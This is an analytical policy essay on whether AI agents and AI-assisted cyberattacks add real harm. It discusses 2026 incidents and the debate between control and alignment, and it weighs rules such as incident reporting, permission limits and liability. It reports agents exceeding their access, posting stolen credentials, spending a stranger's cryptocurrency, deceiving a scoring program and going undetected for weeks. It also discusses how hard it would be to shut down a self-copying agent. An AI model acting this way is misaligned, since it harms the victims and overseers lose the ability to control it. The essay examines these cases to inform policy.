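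But marketing is a poor explanation for the breach. A guest in Tech Policy Press' *How the OpenAI Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI* said that "no lab would want this incident", and the breach led to a Senate inquiry into OpenAI. Hugging Face had also announced the attack before OpenAI linked its own agents to it. Suspicion is more useful for claims that outsiders can't check, such as those about Anthropic's research speed, where the evidence is redacted. Even there, Anthropic may have an incentive to understate its speed because of the threshold in its own safety policy.

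Another incentive, the profit from selling more capable agents, increases the danger without making reports of it less true. According to the Hindustan Times opinion article *Preventing a Jurassic Park moment for AI*, a system that answers questions is useful, but one that operates computers and makes transactions is far more profitable. A company that needs to recover its spending on data centres therefore has a reason to sell agents with more access, whether or not the agents are ready for it.

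### Use outside tests

Agents have taken unauthorised actions against real companies and government websites, and human attackers have used Claude for espionage. But most of the unauthorised actions began in developers' own tests, often with safeguards off. The Hindustan Times article concludes that "the recklessness was human". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides more important issues.

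Both may be right about the language and the blame, but the break-ins still happened, and Hugging Face was attacked even if the cause was a badly run test. Human fault matters a great deal in deciding who is liable. The objection does expose a gap in the evidence, because nobody knows how often agents break into systems when ordinary customers use them.

AI's role in an attack is often hard to establish. After the PHP flaws became public, one group of attackers took control of 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, including two belonging to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* reports that the researchers who disclosed the attacks found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' servers but had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. AI's role is clearer in the Claude espionage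 campaign, although the main account of that campaign comes from Anthropic.

### Whether defences stop enough

The PHP episode also gives the best support for the claim that defences are inadequate. Sundararajan explains in *Black October* that researchers had raised the possibility of such an attack as early as 2004, but nobody could reproduce one until AI helped. Volunteers did much of the repair work, and the official fix did not cover older versions of PHP. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which protects websites, claimed that attempted attacks rose from thousands before the leak to millions afterwards. He expects AI to keep uncovering flaws for a long time, according to IBTimes UK's *'Black October' Alert*.

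Rules meant to stop attackers can also hinder defenders. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that during its breach, Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones. This was probably because the American models' safeguards refused requests that looked like hacking.

Joshua Saxe, who used to lead work on AI security at Meta, thinks defenders have the advantage. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he argues that they far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software with AI before releasing it. The results of the PHP attacks partly support his view. Hacktron reports that attempts were widespread but confirmed break-ins were much rarer, because an attacker has to adapt the exploit to each target. Wiz, which helped find the flaws, saw no complete successful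 attack in its own data.

That protection may not last. In tests by Hacktron, a security company, frontier models adapted the exploit to a new target in hours, while the open-weight models it tried failed. Hacktron expects the gap to narrow. The defence also included taking public websites offline, which governments cannot do every month.

Saxe said in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that the industry knew incidents like OpenAI's could happen and didn't take basic measures to prevent them. This kind of failure supports the claim that defences are inadequate now. Some people cite it as a reason for calm because the remedies already exist. That is good news about the future, but the remedies won't prevent incidents until the industry uses them.

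### Harm that people would not have caused anyway

The added harm of AI is the harm with it minus the harm that would have happened without it. Suppose criminals would break into 100 companies a year without AI. With AI, they break into 130, and they use it in 60 of those break-ins. A report of "60 AI-assisted attacks" would be accurate, but the added harm is 30 break-ins.

If companies also use AI to find and repair flaws, and the total falls to 90, then AI as a whole has made companies safer, even though the total would be lower still if criminals did not have it. People who want to keep the best models from criminals and people who want defenders to have them can both cite these numbers correctly.

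Unauthorised actions and misuse differ in how much of the harm would have happened without AI. No person had planned the attack on Hugging Face, so none of the modest harm the agents did there would have happened without them. Cybercrime does far more damage in total, but much of it would happen anyway.

Saxe argues that a skilled, well-funded team can already get into any organisation. He adds that AI has been able to help deceive people for several years, yet attackers haven't revolutionised their methods. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026). They say that most cybercriminals are surprisingly low-tech, and that turning a break-in into money limits them more than the break-in itself. If so, making break-ins easier might add little to the danger.

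The best reply is that skilled teams are few and expensive. A model that does part of their work lets people without such a team attack, and lets existing teams attack more often. The difficulty of making money from attacks also doesn't deter a hostile state or a vandal. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves compare what might be coming to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 and disrupted thousands of computers without earning its author anything. They are unsure whether AI will favour attackers, but they think the evidence is strong enough to justify urgent action.

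The harm these abilities add is difficult to measure because crime has other causes. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mentions a suspected theft of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency at the end of October, but warns that the theft is a poor guide to new harm because the industry has a long history of hacks. He also reports that emergency teams that respond to breaches are under strain. This strain is evidence of a burden, since the teams were working to prevent damage that might otherwise have followed.

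For unauthorised access and cybercrime, all four premises have reasonable support, though the size of the added harm is very uncertain. The case is much weaker for mass casualties. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats such an attack as a credible concern, but it relies on hypothetical scenarios and predictions about how the first one might happen. A model's ability to take over a test network doesn't show that anyone is close to causing mass casualties.

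### "Normal technology" before and after the incidents

Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known critics of the idea that AI is a unique danger. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which were "normal" in their sense even though both transformed society. They rejected treating AI as a separate species. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that many bottlenecks lie between a rise in capability and its effects on the world, good or bad. He expects those effects to take decades.

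This argument is strong for hospitals, which have to train staff and satisfy regulators before they can hand work to AI, but weak for crime, because attackers have no regulator to satisfy. Narayanan and Kapoor now describe cyberattack as an urgent risk with "unique properties" that allow agents to carry it out autonomously.

In their September essay, they also admit three mistakes. They had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as cybersecurity, while remaining poor at others.

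They believe that AI control deserves more investment than alignment. Control means restraining a model from outside, with barriers and monitoring, whatever the model tends to do. They think known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but that more capable agents will need better ones. The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's organisation, doubts that control can be enough. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six theses of the original essay, including the claims that control can work without alignment and that society can give "speculative" risks a low priority.

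Narayanan and Kapoor think the incidents also support their view that dangerous behaviour will become visible gradually. The public learned about misbehaving agents while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. This is encouraging, but the evidence includes only incidents that people noticed. An agent that hid its traces well would not be among them, and OpenAI took more than two months to find out that one of its agents had spent a stranger's cryptocurrency.

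### The argument about losing control

The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares AI development to Russian roulette, but his warning is about superintelligence rather than today's agents. He told AP that the companies themselves admit to "a good chance that human life ends" if they succeed in creating it.

For people to permanently lose control of AI, three further things would have to be true. AI would have to become much more capable than it is now. It would also have to resist correction persistently, not just overstep a limit to finish a task. And people would have to fail to notice the problem or be unable to fix it in time.

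Yoshua Bengio points out that training rewards undetected cheating, which is a reason to expect worse behaviour. Marius Hobbhahn describes observed cases of models deceiving people. His estimate that fully automated AI researchers are two years away is a forecast, and Yann LeCun's doubts about language models are a serious objection to it.

The journalist Derek Thompson explains why people disagree so sharply about growth. Cars changed the world, he writes, but they didn't turn themselves into fighter jets. If AI can keep improving itself, comparisons with earlier technologies may be of little use. The recent acceleration at Anthropic makes continued self-improvement more plausible but does not show that the acceleration will last.

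An AI agent wouldn't need motives to be dangerous, though critics often object to the idea that machines have them. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) rightly points out that the agents' sophisticated behaviour doesn't require them to feel loyalty or fear death, and that a scientist could describe a virus in similarly dramatic terms. But viruses kill people without having any feelings, and a lasting tendency to avoid being stopped would be enough to make an agent dangerous, whatever caused it. OpenAI's agents gave little sign of such a tendency, since they worked much harder to deceive a scoring program than to deceive people.

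OpenAI has called the breach a "warning shot", and The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* asks how far the incidents support the stronger claim about losing control. They are good evidence that a company can fail to supervise its agents for weeks, but much weaker evidence about whether people could regain control afterwards. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Joshua Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center explains that shutting down a rogue agent would require tracing the harm to it, finding the computers it runs on and the people responsible, and having a way to force it offline. OpenAI could do all of this because the agents ran on its own machines. A model that had copied itself to several countries would be much harder to stop, but none of the agents in the 2026 incidents is known to have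 done so.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, AP reports. Narayanan and Kapoor consider probabilities of existential disaster too unreliable to guide policy. Lawmakers can act on break-ins that have already happened without settling that dispute.

### Which rules follow

Many of the leading proposals in Congress address one premise better than the others. The table lists the rule that each premise most directly supports.

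| Premise | Rule | Main weakness of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Current systems have the ability | Capability thresholds that trigger extra precautions | A test may not reflect the tools that customers later connect |
| People use it, or agents show it, outside tests | Mandatory incident reporting | Reports come after the harm |
| Defences do not stop enough | Limits on agents' permissions, with monitoring and a way to stop them | Attackers can remove limits from models they run themselves |
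| The harm is serious and would not have happened anyway | Liability | Victims need a defendant they can identify and who can pay |

The World Internet Conference recommends setting capability thresholds before deployment where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also wants operators to remain able to take over from a system, reduce its functions or shut it down. Deciding what to test for is difficult. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that methods for foreseeing misuse are still immature, partly because a model's capabilities depend on its prompts and tools. It also finds that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

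Incident reporting would produce the missing evidence, so it would be useful even to someone who doubts that AI adds much harm. Reports of near misses would help most, because they would show how often agents try something forbidden and fail.

An agent's permissions need attention during a task as well as at its start. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, criticises OpenAI for relying on a judgment it made about the model when the test began. He argues that each new capability an agent gains should prompt a new decision about its tools and whether the task should continue. An agent at OpenAI posted stolen login details the day before the break-in at Hugging Face. If the monitoring had worked, a rule that paused any agent that obtained new credentials could have stopped the attack then.

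Liability depends most directly on added harm, because a court generally asks whether the damage would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Hugging Face would have a fairly simple case against the operator of the agents. The victim of a criminal who used a chatbot would have a harder case, since the criminal might have succeeded without the chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. The DT Next editorial, like Paul Ohm at the Senate hearing, raises strict liability, and compares AI companies to someone whose pet tiger bites a neighbour.

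Some agents may have no owner to sue. Joseph and two colleagues therefore propose sorting AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them, as medieval English law did with animals. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* explains that the law held owners responsible for dangerous dogs, while people hunted down wolves. Liability is of little use against a dangerous agent with no owner, so the ability to find it and shut it down becomes essential.

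### The China objection

According to *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026), President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". Many opponents of regulation reason the same way, and add that China would not slow down if America did.

This objection applies to one response, not to any of the four premises. A hospital's computers are no safer from an attacking model if the country that made it is ahead in a race. If China is also building such systems, the danger is greater. Harvard Magazine reports that researchers have already caught Chinese-made agents using credentials without authorisation.

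The objection is strongest against a pause, because a country that pauses is at a disadvantage if others carry on. It has some force against capability thresholds, which can delay a release, and against restrictions that drive defenders to Chinese models, as happened at Hugging Face. It has very little force against incident reporting or limits on what agents can reach, because measures such as replacing default passwords at a water utility improve safety whatever China does.

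China might accept some safeguards. The World Internet Conference's report recommends shared safety tests and cross-border reporting of incidents. Its writing group works in Beijing, and its contributors include people from Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. The recommendations are not binding and do not represent the Chinese government's position, so American negotiators would still have to find out how many of them China would accept and how to verify compliance.
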